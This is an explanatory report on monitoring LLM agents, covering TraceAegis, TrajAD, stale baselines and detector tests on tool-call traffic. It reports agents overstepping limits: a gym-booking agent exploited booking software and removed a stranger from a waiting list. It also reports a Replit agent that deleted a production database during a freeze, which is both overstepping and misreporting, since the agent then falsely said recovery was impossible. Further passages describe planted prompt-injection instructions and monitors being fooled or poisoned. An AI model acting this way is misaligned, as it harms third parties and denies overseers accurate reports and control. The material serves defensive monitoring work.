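The check on content also depended more on the language model than the check on sequence did. In the purchasing scenario, TraceAegis caught all 150 runs with a new sequence of steps, whichever model it used. Of the 150 runs with a familiar sequence but the wrong content, it caught 130 with the best models and only 64 with Gemma. Steps in the wrong order are therefore easier to detect than wrong content, at least for an agent with a rigid workflow.

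The researchers removed parts of the system one at a time in the hospital scenario to find out which mattered. Removing the levels lowered the F1 score with DeepSeek-V3 from 0.965 to 0.756, because the rules for different departments were mixed together. Removing the rules instead lowered it to 0.908.

One weakness of the dataset is that abnormal runs also differ from normal ones in length. The hospital agent's normal runs average 4.7 tool calls, while those with a new sequence average 3.4 and those with the wrong content average 6.6. A detector that only counted calls might have separated some abnormal runs from normal runs, but the researchers do not report such a comparison. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) points out that about half of the test runs were abnormal, which makes the precision much higher than it would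 be in daily use.

TraceAegis was also tested at a technology company, on an agent that looks for vulnerabilities in software. The testers planted instructions in a configuration file, which made the agent write its report before it had verified its findings. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 staged deviations from the usual sequence (94%). This test is better evidence than the artificial scenarios, although the attacks ran in a controlled environment and the company does not report how many false alarms normal work triggered.

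TraceAegis also needs examples of every workflow. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) describes the need for labelled templates in each scenario as TraceAegis's main limitation. Setting aside the 300 normal runs used for testing left about 1,000 per scenario for learning. A company that handles invoices could collect that many quickly, but would still have to check that they were harmless. A company that uses an agent for a different research question every day has no single workflow for TraceAegis to learn.

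### TrajAD and the first faulty step

TrajAD does not need a separate profile for each workflow. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, trained a small language model on many kinds of tasks to decide whether a run contains an error and, if so, at which step it began. Unlike TraceAegis, TrajAD also reads the agent's reasoning text. It looks for three kinds of error:

- The agent fails at the task because of flawed reasoning or a wrong action.
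- It completes the task but takes unnecessary steps, for instance by going round in a loop.
- It continues when it should stop, because the task is impossible or already finished.

The training data came from 34,436 successful runs in mathematics, reasoning, programming, web browsing and simulated physical tasks. The researchers inserted an error, such as a wrong tool or a false conclusion, at a chosen step, so they knew where each error was. They then had a language model write the rest of the run as if the agent had not noticed. They paired the resulting 31,742 faulty runs with the originals, for a total of 63,484. In a sample of 500, human reviewers agreed with the type of error in 96.2% of cases and with its location in 94.5%.

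TrajAD is a version of Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run on a single graphics card. The researchers trained it on 90% of the data and tested it on the rest.

| | Precision | Recall | Macro-F1 | Correct step and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrajAD | 82.9% | 82.5% | 81.8% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3-4B without the training | 79.1% | 69.0% | 70.4% | 5.5% |
| Best untrained model in each column | 79.1% | 69.6% | 70.4% | 9.1% |

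Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for normal and faulty runs. The last column counts an answer only if it names the exact step and describes the error in words similar to the reference. Liu, Zhang and colleagues added the second condition because models often guessed the right step without recognising the error. This condition may exaggerate TrajAD's lead, since training also taught the model how the reference answers are worded. Even so, TrajAD failed to identify and explain the error in almost half of the faulty runs.

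The researchers then left the simulated physical tasks out of the training and tested the model on them. The macro-F1 for detection fell only slightly, from 83.8% after full training to 83.1%, but the score for locating the error fell from 52.5% to 38.3%. A company could therefore probably use TrajAD to find suspicious runs on an unfamiliar task, but should not rely on it to find the exact step that went wrong.

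The error's location matters because TrajAD is meant to let an agent go back to the step before the error and try again. Retrying works for a calculation or a draft, but not for a payment that has already left the bank. TrajAD checks the run at fixed intervals, so an irreversible action could happen between two checks.

Abbasi and colleagues note that TrajAD's tests cover procedural errors, not attacks. An agent that follows a planted instruction may work efficiently, make no mistakes and stop at the right time. TrajAD is a promising way to find an agent's own errors, but the results give little evidence of whether it would detect the planted sentence in the invoice.

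### When the baseline becomes stale

A learned baseline is valid only for the agent and the process that produced it. If the company changes the invoice agent's system prompt (its standing instructions) to require checking each supplier's tax number before drafting a payment, every run will contain a transition that isn't in the baseline. At 40 invoices a day, the analysts would soon stop reading the alerts. A new approval procedure would have the same effect.

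Replacing the language model can cause subtler changes. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) compared several versions of Anthropic's Claude on the same programming requests. One version wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and another wrapped its answers in additional data. A database function written by one model passed all its tests on the first day and failed one the next, which the paper takes as a sign of an unannounced change by the provider. Random variation between answers could also explain the difference, since this was a small test done by hand.

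A company may not know that its model has changed, because providers can point a model name to an updated version without telling the customer. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites researchers who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

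New tools can also change which detector works best. Abbasi and colleagues trained several detectors on artificial traces, then hid the names of a growing share of the tools. Once fewer than about half of the tool calls used familiar tools, detectors that had been ahead fell behind, because the unfamiliar tools produced inputs absent from the training data. Randomly leaving out tool names during training largely prevented this.

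If the monitor relearns from recent runs to fix this, it will also learn from the bad ones. Suppose the planted sentence appears in many invoices and the agent changes a supplier's bank account in 20 of the next 1,000 runs. If nobody notices and the monitor relearns from those 1,000 runs, the probability of the step rises from 0.2% to 2%, and its surprise falls from 9 bits to 5.6. That is below the alarm threshold of 8, so the repeated attack no longer triggers an alarm.

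Process models have the same problem. Rozinat and van der Aalst show that if the insurance company changed its diagram to let staff skip the expert, every claim in the log would fit perfectly, including the 51 that had broken the rule. They leave it to somebody who knows the business to decide whether to change the diagram or what the staff do.

If a bad run gets into TraceAegis's examples, the run's sequences will count as familiar until somebody rebuilds the profile from clean data. New runs can add relations between tools to the model but cannot invalidate old ones.

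### Versioned baselines and fixed rules

A safer way to update is to keep a separate baseline for each version of the agent. The company stores each baseline with the exact model, system prompt, tools and business process, and compares each run only with the matching baseline. When any of these changes, the company tests the new version before building a new baseline, and keeps the old baseline in case it has to reverse the change.

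Forrest and colleagues did something similar in 1996. They sent their standard set of messages again for every operating system version and sendmail configuration they tried, and built a new record each time. Because the messages were artificial, they knew that none contained an attack. In *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (1998), Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji also collected normal behaviour from live use. Live runs cover situations that nobody thought to include in a test set, but somebody has to check them before the monitor learns from them.

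*RADE* (2026) offers a simple measure for comparing two versions. The company gives both the same set of test requests and calculates the share for which they choose a different outcome:

D = P(outcome of the old version ≠ outcome of the new version)

If the two versions handle 6 of 200 stored invoices differently, D is 3%. Somebody should look at those six invoices, although the difference alone does not mean the new version is worse. D measures only differences in the type of outcome, such as answering or asking for approval, so it would not show that the new version approves a payment to the right supplier for the wrong amount.

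The company should also test the old version against itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites an older study in which the same version of a model gave a different answer in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases when asked again, so a D of 3% could be ordinary variation. Repeating the test regularly, even when nothing has officially changed, might let the company notice a silent update.

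*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a much stricter procedure. When the provider releases a new model version, the company suspends the agent, discards the old baseline and stored runs, and restarts the agent only after it passes a new validation. The procedure allows no exceptions for the two highest risk categories. This makes sense for an agent that can move money, but for one that summarises meeting notes, the interruption would probably be worse than a few days of unreliable alerts.

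Fixed rules avoid most of this work in a stable workflow. A rule that every payment needs a manager's approval stays valid whichever model runs the agent, and changes only when the company deliberately changes its procedure. A useful rule for the invoice agent would forbid any run from both changing a supplier's bank details and drafting a payment to that supplier. In the example, this rule would have caught the faulty run but also raised two false alarms in the previous 1,000 runs. The company would need another rule to catch an attacker who gets the account changed in one run and waits for a later run to pay it.

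*AgentLTL* (2026) applies such rules to agents' traces. It builds on conformance checking and uses temporal logic, a formal notation for conditions such as "before" and "eventually". In one of its examples, an agent answers a question about program code twice and gives the same correct answer both times, but in one run it never looks anything up. A test of the answer alone would accept both runs, but a rule requiring a look-up would catch the run without one.

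Liu, Ruan and colleagues developed TraceAegis because trying to write a complete set of rules takes a lot of work and still leaves gaps. Their objection is strong for agents with many tools, but weaker for an invoice agent whose normal run has four tool calls. A few rules can cover the steps where the invoice agent could lose money, and a learned baseline can help find deviations nobody foresaw. For an agent that does research or writes software, nobody can list the permitted sequences in advance. Even a baseline with few false alarms can only show that such an agent's run was unusual, not whether the user asked for it.

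## Comparing commands, actions and reports: the gym-booking and Replit incidents

A monitor has to compare an agent's actions with the user's command to tell whether the user asked for them. It should also compare the actions with the agent's report, which is often all the user reads. An output-command mismatch is a difference among what an agent was told to do, what it did and what it reported. In the gym-booking incident, an assistant went further than its user wanted and told him so. In the Replit incident, a coding agent disobeyed an order to change nothing and then misinformed its user about the damage.

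### The gym waiting list

Andrew Bird, who works in the AI industry in Melbourne, wanted an assistant to book his gym classes. He used OpenClaw, an open-source program that gives a language model tools and takes orders by chat message, and ran it with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The incident took place in April and became public in August 2026, according to Sigmalive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, which carries a BBC report.

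Bird first asked his AI agent only to get him into popular gym classes. *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, Bird's own account, says the agent found flaws in the booking software and could book classes months before they were supposed to be available. Sigmalive reports that the agent made these early bookings, but Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* reports that it offered him the option.

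The second request was about a class later that week, for which Bird was fourth on the waiting list. The agent removed the person at the top of the list, which moved Bird up to third. He told it to undo the removal, but it could not.

According to NDTV's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Booking System*, Bird asked if it was possible to move him to the top. Taken literally, this was only a request for an answer and did not authorise any change. In a statement on the case, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) treats the question as a task, which the agent achieved in a way the user "didn’t explicitly approve". On either reading, Bird had not authorised the agent to remove a stranger.

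The agent's report seems to have been accurate. In it, the agent explained that the software did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and added, "I tested this with the person in waitlist position #1". It also gave Bird's new position correctly, as far as anyone can tell.

The evidence for this account is thin, consisting of Bird's word and the agent's messages. The company behind the booking software told ABC News, which broke the story, that it does not discuss specific security matters. Information Age reports considerable public scepticism because Bird's employer sells AI products. Bird has since deleted his post. The case is a useful example for working through the check, but it can't establish how often agents behave like this.

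### The Replit database

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent several days in July 2025 building an app with an AI agent from the programming platform Replit. The agent deleted the app's production database, which held its live data. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

The command was unusually clear. Fortune (2025) reports that the project was under a "code and action freeze", meant to prevent any change to production systems, and that the agent had been explicitly told not to proceed without human approval. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. His confirmation makes the deletion much better established than the action at the gym, because he had good reason to deny it if it were false.

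The agent's reports were a mixture:

| What the agent or its output claimed | What there is to check it against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It had deleted the database against instructions | Masad's statement | True |
| A rollback, which restores an earlier state, would not work | Lemkin tried one | False |
| It had "panicked" when the database appeared empty | Nothing | Cannot be checked |
| Various data and reports during the project | Lemkin's allegation that the agent had made some of them up | Disputed by one side only |

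In a post reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the rollback worked, even though the agent had told him it had destroyed all versions of the database. Replit's documentation contradicted the agent too. The Stack quotes a passage stating that a rollback also covers "any database changes".

SaaStr accuses the agent of trying to conceal the deletion. Fortune leaves open whether the agent made up its answer about the rollback or had no information about the recovery options. Monitoring doesn't require settling this, because the answer was wrong in either case. The agent's explanation of "panic" is even less useful as evidence, because a language model wrote it after the event, in reply to a question, and no log could confirm it.

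### Three lists

The check becomes more precise if the monitor writes down effects. An effect is a change in some system, such as "reservation of member 212 cancelled" or "1,206 records deleted". Tool calls are a poor substitute, because a single call can delete one record or a whole database. For each run, the monitor needs three lists:

- **Command:** the effects that the command permits (*P*), with a mark on those it requires (*Q*)
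- **Record:** the effects recorded by systems that the agent does not control (*A*), such as the database's own log
- **Report:** the effects that the agent claims (*R*)

Writing *X* \ *Y* for everything in *X* that is missing from *Y*, the comparisons are:

- effects beyond the command: *A* \ *P*
- required effects that are missing: *Q* \ *A*
- false claims and omissions in the report: *R* \ *A* and *A* \ *R*

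The table applies the lists to the two incidents and to the invoice agent's faulty run, in which a planted sentence led the agent to replace Northgate Paper's account, ending in 3310, with one ending in 9027. The record for the gym incident is missing, so the table uses the gym-booking agent's messages instead.

| | Gym waiting list | Replit | Invoice with a changed account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted | A better place, by means open to any member | No change to production | Draft payment to 3310, approval request |
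| Recorded | Stranger removed, Bird third | Live data deleted | Register changed to 9027, draft payment to 9027, approval request |
| Reported | The same | Deletion, and no way to recover the data | Payment ready |
| Beyond the command | Removal of the stranger | Deletion | Register change, draft to 9027 |
| Required but missing | First place, if he ordered it | None | Draft to 3310 |
| Report against record | No difference | Claim about recovery is false | Register change left out |

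A company that only compared agents' reports with records of their actions would have found no problem with the gym run, because the agent disclosed what it had done. Comparing the recorded actions with the command reveals a problem in all three runs.

In the Replit incident, that comparison is simple because no changes are permitted during a freeze. Any recorded change to production is a violation, and a few lines of ordinary code could find it. To prevent the deletion, the code would have had to run before each change. After the deletion, the lists of permitted and recorded changes were mainly useful for checking the agent's report. Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing what he now knows, he would have challenged the agent's statements.

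Comparing reports with logs also cannot show whether the claim about recovery is true, because the claim is about what is possible and a log only records what has happened. To check such a claim, somebody has to consult the documentation or try the rollback on a copy.

If the list of permitted effects for the invoice run includes "draft a payment to the registered account", the monitor will allow the payment to 9027, because that is the registered account by the time the agent drafts the payment. The monitor therefore has to save the account number when the run starts. Even then, it will miss a fraud that began in an earlier run, because the wrong number is already in the register, although it could have detected the change to the register during that earlier run.

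The same lists catch the agent that confuses Northgate Paper with Northgate Packaging, because the clerk named one supplier and the finance program recorded a payment to the other. The agent's data labels and sequence of steps would look normal.

These comparisons require an independent record. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Paul Cragg, chief technology officer of the security company NormCyber, advises firms to log every action at the system level, where the agent cannot alter the record, and to check outcomes against that log instead of the agent's summary. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies likewise recommend several independent monitors that compare agents' reports with system logs. An individual using somebody else's website rarely has such a log. Bird could perhaps have looked up his own place on the waiting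 list, but only the booking company could see whom the agent had removed.

### Where the permitted effects come from

The record and the report already exist in some form, but somebody has to create the list of permitted effects, because a command such as "pay the Northgate Paper invoice" doesn't contain one.

For a task that recurs, a company can write a fixed template. The clerk selects the supplier from a menu, and the software fills in the rest:

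| Entry in the template | Value for this run |
|---|---|
| Required effect | One draft payment |
| Recipient | Northgate Paper, as selected by the clerk |
| Account | The one in the register at the start of the run, ending in 3310 |
| Amount | The invoice total, which the manager checks |
| Also permitted | One approval request to the manager |
| Any other change to data | Not permitted |

This check doesn't use a language model, so a planted sentence can't influence it. A genuine change of bank becomes a separate task with its own template, which might require a phone call to the supplier. The drawback is that somebody has to write a template for every task. Bird had also used his assistant for emails, his calendar and restaurant bookings, and few people would write templates for all that.

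A structured plan suits tasks that vary more. Before the agent changes anything, it lists the effects it intends to have, and the user approves the list. For the gym booking, the list might have read "find the waiting list; report whether a higher place is available". The option of removing somebody came up only during the run, so the agent would have had to ask the user to approve a new plan: "cancel the reservation of the person in first place". Bird says he never intended to cancel anyone's spot, so he would presumably have refused.

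The plan should be written before the agent reads any outside text, because an attacker can use that text to influence the plan. CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system, does this by first turning the user's command into a fixed program. The plan also needs protection after approval. The six agencies recommend cryptographic integrity checks for task definitions, which would reveal any edits, and comparing the agent's current objectives with the approved ones before it acts.

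After the deletion, Masad announced a planning-only mode in which users can discuss a project with Replit's agent without risk to their code. This separation is useful, but he announced no comparison between the plan and the later run. Replit also separated the databases. According to its current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to a development database, while the published app uses a production one. This change is more reliable because an agent without access to the live data can't delete it, however it interprets a freeze.

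The most flexible approach is to have a second model interpret the command, because this needs no template and can handle requests nobody has made before. The second model can write the list in advance or judge each action as the agent requests it. OpenAI's automatic reviewer for coding agents does the latter for actions that need elevated permissions. The six agencies recommend a secondary agent that checks new tasks against policy before they run, but they give no error rate for it.

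A company can combine these methods, for example by using templates for payments, approved plans for changes to customer data and a reviewing model for everything else. It could also learn the permitted effects from past runs, but an agent's usual behaviour is a poor guide to what a particular user has asked for.

### How accurate is a model as judge?

Several tests from 2025 and 2026 give a rough idea of how accurate behavioural monitoring is, although each measures something slightly different. Uber's detector, which receives the user's prompt as well as the tool calls, missed a third of the harmful tasks but raised no false alarms.

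The TraceAegis tests are more relevant to the question of fit. Three language models judged the runs without a learned workflow and found between 35% and 78% of the abnormal ones. However, these were easy cases, with a short request and a handful of tool calls.

Neither test shows whether the judge misread the command or misread the run. A better test would give the judge a command and a list of recorded effects, have people mark each effect as required, permitted or outside the command, and count the judge's errors separately for clear and vague commands.

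Errors also accumulate over a run. If a model wrongly rejects a share *f* of harmless effects and judges *k* of them independently, it interrupts a harmless run with probability:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

If *f*, the false-alarm rate per effect, is 1%, an invoice run with two effects to judge has a 2% chance of at least one false alarm, and a programming run with 20 has an 18% chance. Real errors are not fully independent, so the true figures may be lower, but a reviewer that looks very accurate on single actions can still be a nuisance on long tasks. Ordinary code can reduce false alarms by approving the obvious cases and sending only the rest to the model.

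Using the acting model as its own judge would be cheaper. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Information Age that the latest models from the top laboratories usually reject the kind of behaviour seen at the gym, but he gave no figures. The agent's apology to Bird gives little reason to trust its judgement. According to The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website*, the agent wrote that it should have used a "dry-run approach", meaning a test that changes nothing. The outlet points out that the agent expressed regret for its method, not for the act itself.

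Anthropic's Mythos 5 did even worse in simulations of its GitHub attack, continuing the attack even when it had the facts that usually led it to call the attack out of scope. A separate judge may not have such facts. In the gym case, it would need to know that the reservation belonged to another person, but the agent's request might show only a number.

### Vague commands, side steps and misleading text

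Many commands don't specify which effects are allowed. "Move me up the waiting list" could mean checking for cancellations every hour, writing to the gym, or removing the people ahead of the user. Asking the user about every possible reading would make the agent useless, and choosing the broadest reading would permit almost anything.

A workable compromise is to sort effects into permitted, forbidden and unclear, and to handle the unclear ones according to the harm they could do. The agent may go ahead if the effect is reversible and affects only the user. Otherwise it has to ask. It would have to ask before removing the stranger from the list, because that affects somebody else and is hard to undo. Cragg gives similar advice in ITPro, recommending human approval for anything irreversible, including deletions, payments, access changes and messages to outsiders. The six agencies add that designers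 or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary.

Some orders also apply for longer than one message. Lemkin's freeze was a standing instruction in a project that had already taken more than 100 hours. A monitor that derived its list from only the latest message could have missed it. Standing orders therefore need to be stored outside the conversation, and every new list has to comply with them until the user lifts them.

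Comparing an agent's actions with the user's commands can raise too many alarms when a task requires steps the user didn't mention. To fix one error in a program, an agent may have to install a package, create temporary files and restart a test server. No list can name every such step in advance, so it is easier to define where these steps are allowed, for instance in the run's own working folder but not in production. This rule is coarse, but it would have let Replit's agent keep experimenting during the freeze without putting the live data at risk.

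Text that misleads the agent can also mislead a reviewing model that reads it. If the reviewer gets the whole trace of the invoice run, including the planted sentence that the supplier has changed banks, it may conclude, like the agent, that updating the register is part of the task. A reviewer that sees only the clerk's command and the recorded effects is much harder to fool, because it never reads the planted sentence.

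That separation is not always possible. If the user tells the agent to follow the instructions in a document, the permitted effects are described there, so somebody has to read it. AgentArmor, the data-flow monitor, missed most of the attacks planted in documents of this kind. The agent's reasoning can also mislead a reviewer. Anthropic found that its own monitor would probably have accepted Mythos 5's justifications. The reviewer should therefore check the agent's explanations against the record.

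### When the user may not give the order

In the six agencies' malicious insider scenario, the agent installs the security patch and cleans up the firewall logs, as the user asked. If it also reports both actions, the lists of commands, actions and reports match, and the monitor raises no alert even though the insider has just erased evidence.

"Clean up" is itself vague, and a cautious agent might have moved old entries to an archive. But a clearer command would not have helped, since this user wanted the logs gone. The monitor has to ask a further question about each effect, which is whether this user may order it. With *C* for the effects the user has commanded and *U* for those the user has the right to order, the permitted effects are only those in both:

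*P* = *C* ∩ *U*

The user in the scenario is outside the privileged IT group, so deleting the logs is not in *U*. The agent could delete them because its account had broad write access. The agencies call this a "confused deputy", in which a user with few privileges gets a more privileged agent to do what the user could not do directly. An ordinary access check allows the deletion because the check is based on the agent's rights.

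The monitor can use the right *U* only if the user's identity stays attached to the command, even when one agent hands the task to another. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend checking the caller's identity against user groups and requiring cryptographic signatures on authorised commands. A signature from the original user would let the last agent in the chain verify who gave the command.

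An administrator with the right to manage the logs would still pass this check. The guidance therefore proposes holding every request to delete logs or audit records until a human approves it, which helps only if the approver is not the person who made the request. Logs warrant this extra protection because the monitor may compare the agent's report with them.

Checking the user's rights also stops the clerk from switching Northgate Paper's account to a friend's, if the company lets only someone else change bank details. At the gym, even an explicit order from Bird to remove the person in first place would have failed this check, because a member has no right to cancel another member's reservation. The booking software should have enforced that rule, but it accepted the request, so a monitor on Bird's side would have had to infer the gym's rules.

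## How well detectors work: tests on tool-call traffic

To compare an agent's actions with its command, a monitor has to read the agent's tool calls, which may contain salaries, passwords or letters from customers. A company might prefer to store only metadata about each call, such as the tool's name and the length of the result, much as network flow records do for network traffic. A study from May 2026 measured how much worse a detector performs without the content.

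### The data and the detectors

Sultan Zavrak, a computer engineer at Duzce University in Turkey, describes the tests in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*. His main dataset, RAS-Eval, covers 80 tasks involving calendars, alarms, files, databases and web searches. It contains 605 harmless runs and 3,797 runs with an attack. In 7% of the attacks, the attacker changes the arguments of a tool call, for instance by substituting another file path. In 11%, a compromised tool returns a wrong result, such as "false" instead of "true" for a safety check. The rest combine the two methods.

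Zavrak gave the detectors two different descriptions of each call:

| Description | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Metadata | The tool's name, the length of the result, and a number computed from the arguments, which can show that two calls had the same arguments but not what they were |
| Content | 384 numbers that represent the meaning of the arguments and 384 that represent the meaning of the result |

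The metadata leave out timing. The study therefore can't show whether a sudden burst of calls, for example, would give an attack away.

Some detectors were neural networks that treat a run as a graph. They link each call to the next one and to any later call whose arguments contain text from its result. A simpler neural network pooled the numbers for all the calls and ignored the links. Zavrak gave the same pooled numbers to several older methods, including XGBoost and random forest, which combine many decision trees. All the detectors analyse a run after it has ended, so they can support an investigation but can't block a payment.

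The main measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attacked run higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### What the content adds

With metadata alone, a graph network called GraphSAGE reached an AUROC of 0.640, and its score varied widely when Zavrak repeated the test with different splits. With content, the same network reached 0.917. The best results came from the decision trees:

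| Detector, using content | AUROC | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE | 0.917 | 77% | 11% |
| Neural network without links | 0.896 | 77% | 14% |
| Random forest | 0.974 | 97% | 19% |
| XGBoost | 0.975 | 93% | 7% |

The links between calls helped little, if at all. A company that stores the content can therefore use a fairly cheap and ordinary classifier.

Metadata did badly partly because the attacks in this dataset mostly change what a call contains, not which tools the agent calls. The list of tool names therefore looks the same with and without an attack. In the invoice example, by contrast, the planted sentence makes the agent edit the supplier register, and that extra call shows up in the metadata. An AUROC of 0.640 is therefore not an upper limit for metadata in general. Zavrak also tested the decision trees only on content, and they might have done better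 with metadata than the neural networks did.

Detection based on content can also miss attacks that change only the arguments. In one test, GraphSAGE caught 37% (21 of 57) of these attacks, compared with 87% of those that changed both arguments and results. Replacing one file path with another barely changes the 384 numbers, and replacing an account number that ends in 3310 with one that ends in 9027 would probably change them just as little. For a field like an account number, comparing the value with the one saved at the start of the run is simpler and more reliable.

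The detectors also did much worse on a second dataset, ATBench, where runs are short (typically two or three calls) and the attacks are subtler. Random forest had the highest AUROC there, at 0.784. It found 61% of the attacked runs and wrongly flagged 21% of the harmless ones.

### Tasks and attacks the detector has not met

In the main tests, Zavrak used 70% of the tasks for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for testing, so the detector had never met the test tasks. He then tried the more common method of splitting the runs at random, which puts runs of the same task in both training and test sets. These are the AUROC scores of another graph network, GAT:

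| Input | New tasks | Random split | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.640 | 0.898 | 0.258 |
| Content | 0.891 | 0.992 | 0.101 |

Different tasks use different tools, so after a random split the detector can identify a task by its tools and predict the usual outcome for that task. It scores well while learning little about attacks. On its own, the 0.898 score would make metadata look nearly sufficient for detecting them.

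A random split can be a realistic test for a detector that monitors an agent doing the same task all day, such as processing invoices, because the tasks in training will resemble those in use. But the detector would also need examples of attacks on that task, and most companies have none.

Zavrak tested the detectors on new tasks, but every kind of attack in those tasks also appeared in the training data. The results therefore give no evidence about how well the detectors would catch a method nobody had used before.

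Another weakness is that the harmless runs come from agents using eight language models, but all the attacked runs come from agents using one, GLM-4-Flash. A detector could score well by recognising that model's style. Zavrak found that metadata do not reveal the model, but he could not rule out that content does. The high scores come from content, so some of its lead over metadata may be an artefact of the dataset.

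### A 66.7% failure and a 98% success

Zavrak cites two earlier studies that use traces in the format of OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. He gives a false positive rate of 66.7% for one and "up to 98% detection" for the other. The original papers measure different things, so these figures don't show that one method is useless and the other almost perfect.

The 66.7% comes from Del Rosario (2026), in *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*. He trained a language model with eight billion parameters on 80,851 examples, an estimated 90% of which concerned attacks. (Zavrak's comparison table wrongly lists the detector as XGBoost or random forest.) The model then had to label 30 traces as benign, suspicious or malicious:

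| | Called benign | Called suspicious | Called malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 harmless traces | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 15 harmful traces | 0 | 6 | 9 |

The false positive rate of 66.7% is correct, since the model called 10 of the 15 harmless traces malicious, but it understates how badly the model did. The model called more harmless traces malicious than harmful ones. For example, it mistook an agent's work for data theft when the agent had queried a database, made a PDF and emailed the report. It also called no trace benign, so if "suspicious" counts as an alarm, it flagged every trace. However, with only 15 harmless traces, the true false positive rate could be anywhere from about 38% to 88%.

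The same model had answered 74% of 70 multiple-choice security questions correctly, so knowing about attacks did not help it recognise ordinary work. Del Rosario also tried a more detailed prompt, which explained that most company workflows are harmless and gave two worked examples. The scores did not change, and he concludes that prompts cannot correct a bias from training.

That conclusion probably holds for his model but not for detectors in general. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested 23 models on artificial tool calls before and after adding examples and counterexamples to each written rule. Recall rose for all 23, and false alarms fell for 21. One model wrongly interrupted 30.6% of 252 harmless actions before the change and 4.8% afterwards. Beno works for Agent Approve, which has a commercial interest in such checks. His models also judged single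 calls, which is easier than judging a whole trace.

The 98% accuracy figure comes from an IBM Research paper, *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (Pathak, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). XGBoost correctly labelled 98.03% of all runs of a stock market assistant. It caught 425 of the 438 faulty runs, a recall of 97.03%. The published scores imply one false alarm on about 271 normal runs, a false positive rate of 0.4%. On a second assistant, which helps with research and writing, they imply six false alarms on 49 normal runs, or 12%.

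A "silent failure" in this study is a fault that need not produce an error message and does not involve an attack. For example, the agent may take an irrelevant path or get stuck in a loop. The labelling also made the detector's task easier. Pathak and colleagues labelled a run faulty if it used the same agent or tool twice, then gave the detector the total number of steps and the number of different steps. These numbers differ whenever a step is repeated, so the detector could work out much of the labelling rule from its input. Under this rule, an invoice agent that looked up two suppliers in one run would be faulty.

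| | Del Rosario | Pathak and colleagues, stock market |
|---|---|---|
| Looks for | Attacks | Faults |
| Detector | Retrained language model | XGBoost on 16 features of a run |
| Test runs | 30, half of them harmful | About 709, of which 62% faulty |
| Recall | 60% | 97% |
| False positive rate | 66.7% | 0.4% |

Even the last row doesn't show which method is better, because the two detectors were tested on different problems. The 13 faulty runs that XGBoost missed are more relevant to attacks, because most took a short wrong path without loops or errors, as a well-planned attack might. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a related difficulty with omissions, which barely change the shape of a run. It cites a test that used language models as judges to detect agents wrongly claiming success. No combination of the five judges and five prompts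 achieved an AUROC above 0.65.

### Ten thousand runs a day

In all these tests, at least one run in three was harmful or faulty. At work, harmful runs are much rarer, which lowers precision. With *b* for the share of runs that are harmful:

precision = recall × *b* / (recall × *b* + false positive rate × (1 − *b*))

Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 runs a day, 2 of them harmful, and the detector has a recall of 95%. It flags 1.9 harmful runs a day on average. The false positive rate determines how many of the other 9,998 it flags as well:

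| False positive rate | Harmless runs flagged per day | Harmful runs flagged per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66.7% | 6,669 | 1.9 | 0.03% |
| 1% | 100 | 1.9 | 2% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 1.9 | 66% |

At the 7% that XGBoost achieved on RAS-Eval, analysts would get about 700 false alarms a day.

Most alarms are true only at the lowest false-alarm rate in the table, 0.01%. To show with 95% confidence that a detector's rate is below that, a tester needs about 30,000 harmless runs with no false alarms. Zavrak's tests on RAS-Eval had roughly 120 harmless runs each.

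The meaning of a published rate also depends on whether it refers to calls or runs. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests detectors on agents that somebody tries to recruit into leaking information. When one detector was set to wrongly flag 5% of calls, 59% of runs contained at least one false alarm. The share would have been about 69% if false alarms were independent, but they clustered in the same runs. When the researchers instead allowed false alarms in at most 5% of harmless runs, the detector caught only 26% of the leaking runs by their first leak.

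### Requiring two signals

A company can reduce false alarms by alerting analysts only if two detectors flag the same run. Suppose each has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. If their errors are independent, the chance that both flag a harmless run is 1% × 1% = 0.01%. Recall falls to 95% × 95% = 90%, but the company's false alarms drop from 100 a day to one.

If the errors are not independent, the calculation becomes:

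P(both flag a harmless run) = P(first flags it) × P(second flags it, given that the first did)

The last factor can be far higher than 1%. This table keeps recall independent and changes only how many false alarms the detectors share:

| Rule for raising an alarm | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Either detector, independent errors | 199 | 1% |
| Both detectors, independent errors | 1 | 64% |
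| Both detectors, half of the false alarms shared | 50 | 3% |
| Both detectors, all false alarms shared | 100 | 2% |

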